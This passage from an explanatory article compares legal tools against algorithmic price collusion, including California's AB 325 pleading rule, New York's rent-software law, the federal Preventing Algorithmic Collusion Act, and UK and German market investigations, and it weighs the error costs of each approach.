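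The new pleading rule may matter most, since it applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, with or without software. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts it with a stricter federal standard, under which a complaint must also point to evidence against independent action. The Supreme Court's wording in *Twombly* requires only a plausible agreement, so the difference may be smaller. A California judge is less able to dismiss a case because the sellers might have been acting alone, so plaintiffs will get access to the code and data more often. They must still prove the conspiracy at trial.

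Earlier drafts went much further. One version recorded in CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or had trained on competitors' nonpublic data. It would also have let courts presume an illegal agreement if, for example, a vendor gave its program to two or more firms intending them to set prices with it in the same market. Legislators first replaced the presumption with a test of what the user knew or should have known, then dropped that too. The final version adds no rule against two sellers' separate programs learning to collude.

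New York's law, A1417B, covers only rented homes but requires less proof. It took effect in December 2025 and targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting rents, occupancy or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them with an algorithm, and recommending rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly following the recommendations. A tenant or the state has to prove how the software works and what the landlord knew about it, but not that the landlords had promised each other anything.

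The law covers public rents as well as private data, which makes it harder to evade but more likely to cover harmless products. RealPage sued New York's attorney general in 2025, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech. According to Sethi, RealPage also argues in its complaint that the law could apply to setting prices in Microsoft Excel. The company had already sued the city of Berkeley over a local ordinance, which it portrayed as a ban on "the use of math".

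### The federal bill

Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, require companies to disclose that an algorithm sets their prices, and let antitrust authorities audit the algorithm. It would also have courts presume an agreement when direct competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices.

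The presumption would shift the burden of proof in the cases where American judges are already most suspicious. In the Atlantic City case, the guests would still have to show that the hotels' private data passed through the software, but the hotels would then have to disprove an agreement. That data flow is easier to verify than a reward-punishment scheme, because an expert can trace data through a program. In the California case against Yardi, the expert evidence about the data would have kept the presumption from applying.

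The presumption would help little against a vendor that coordinates its customers using public prices, and not at all against independent programs. It might also discourage vendors from pooling data even when their only aim is to improve forecasts. Firms could avoid the presumption by using only old or public data, as RealPage has agreed to do, though their forecasts would probably be somewhat worse.

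### Remedies without an infringement

Some authorities can change how a market works without proving that anyone broke the law. Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can open a market investigation if it reasonably suspects that some feature of a market, such as its structure or firms' conduct, harms competition. If it confirms the harm, it can order changes.

The clearest example is cement. In January 2014 the Competition Commission, the CMA's predecessor, found that the three largest producers in Great Britain were coordinating, and it did not have to find an agreement between them. It required the biggest, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant to create a new competitor. It also delayed the publication of recent production figures and restricted the letters in which producers announced general price increases. These measures made it harder for the producers to watch and signal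 to each other, which tacit coordination depends on.

Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, as section 32f of its competition act. After an inquiry into a sector, the Federal Cartel Office can find a significant and continuing malfunction of competition and order remedies if its other powers seem insufficient. The section lists uniform or coordinated conduct as one such malfunction. Remedies can include a ban on disclosing information that encourages parallel behaviour. The authority can break up a company only as a last resort. It opened its first case under the section in 2025, into fuel wholesaling.

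These powers suit cases like the one in the German petrol study, where margins rose once both stations had adopted the software but nobody knows why. A cartel case would fail because of that uncertainty, but in a market investigation the authority could act on the harm itself if it was confident that the software had caused it.

To choose a remedy, the authority would still need some idea of what is causing the high prices. Hiding rivals' prices from the programs would prevent them from punishing price cuts, but it would also stop them from responding to a cheaper rival, and it could leave in place high prices that the programs set by mistake. If mistakes are the cause, an order requiring more price experiments might work better. An authority unsure of the cause could try one measure in some towns and compare margins there with margins elsewhere, which a court deciding on guilt cannot do.

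### Which mistakes each approach risks

| Approach | Proof required | Likely wrongful findings | Likely missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present cartel law | Agreement or knowing cooperation | Few | Tacit collusion and mistaken high prices |
| Kaplow's rule | Coordinated high prices | Competitors whose demand or costs the court misjudges | Mistaken high prices |
| Harrington's list | A prohibited property in the program | Competitive programs with the same property | Harmful programs without a listed property |
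| Federal presumption | Sensitive data shared through an algorithm to raise prices | Vendors that pool data only for forecasts | Independent programs, and vendors that use public prices |
| Market investigation | Harm to competition | Competitive markets with unusually high margins | Few while the remedy lasts, but firms keep past profits |

How sure a court should be before condemning a firm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly condemning a firm does harm W and missing a real case does harm M, condemning does less expected harm only when the probability of collusion exceeds W / (W + M). If a wrongful condemnation does three times as much harm as a missed case, the court should be at least 75% sure. A threshold that high seems reasonable for prison sentences, large fines and the triple damages that American plaintiffs can claim.

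If the only consequence is an order to change the software, wrongly condemning a program may do a quarter as much harm as leaving a colluding one in place. A 20% probability of collusion is then enough to justify the order. In the earlier example, 32% of the programs that the list condemned were colluding. This is a poor basis for a fine, but it could justify requiring firms to replace the program, especially if good alternatives are cheap. Harrington's list would therefore be safer as a regulation with modest penalties than as a rule that treats using a listed program as price fixing, which is illegal in itself.

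Sethi adds that missed cases are becoming more harmful, because software can keep prices high where human sellers would have given up. The German data offer some support for this, while Werner's experiments gave mixed results. Modest remedies also give firms little reason to avoid collusion, because the worst they can expect is an order to change their program.
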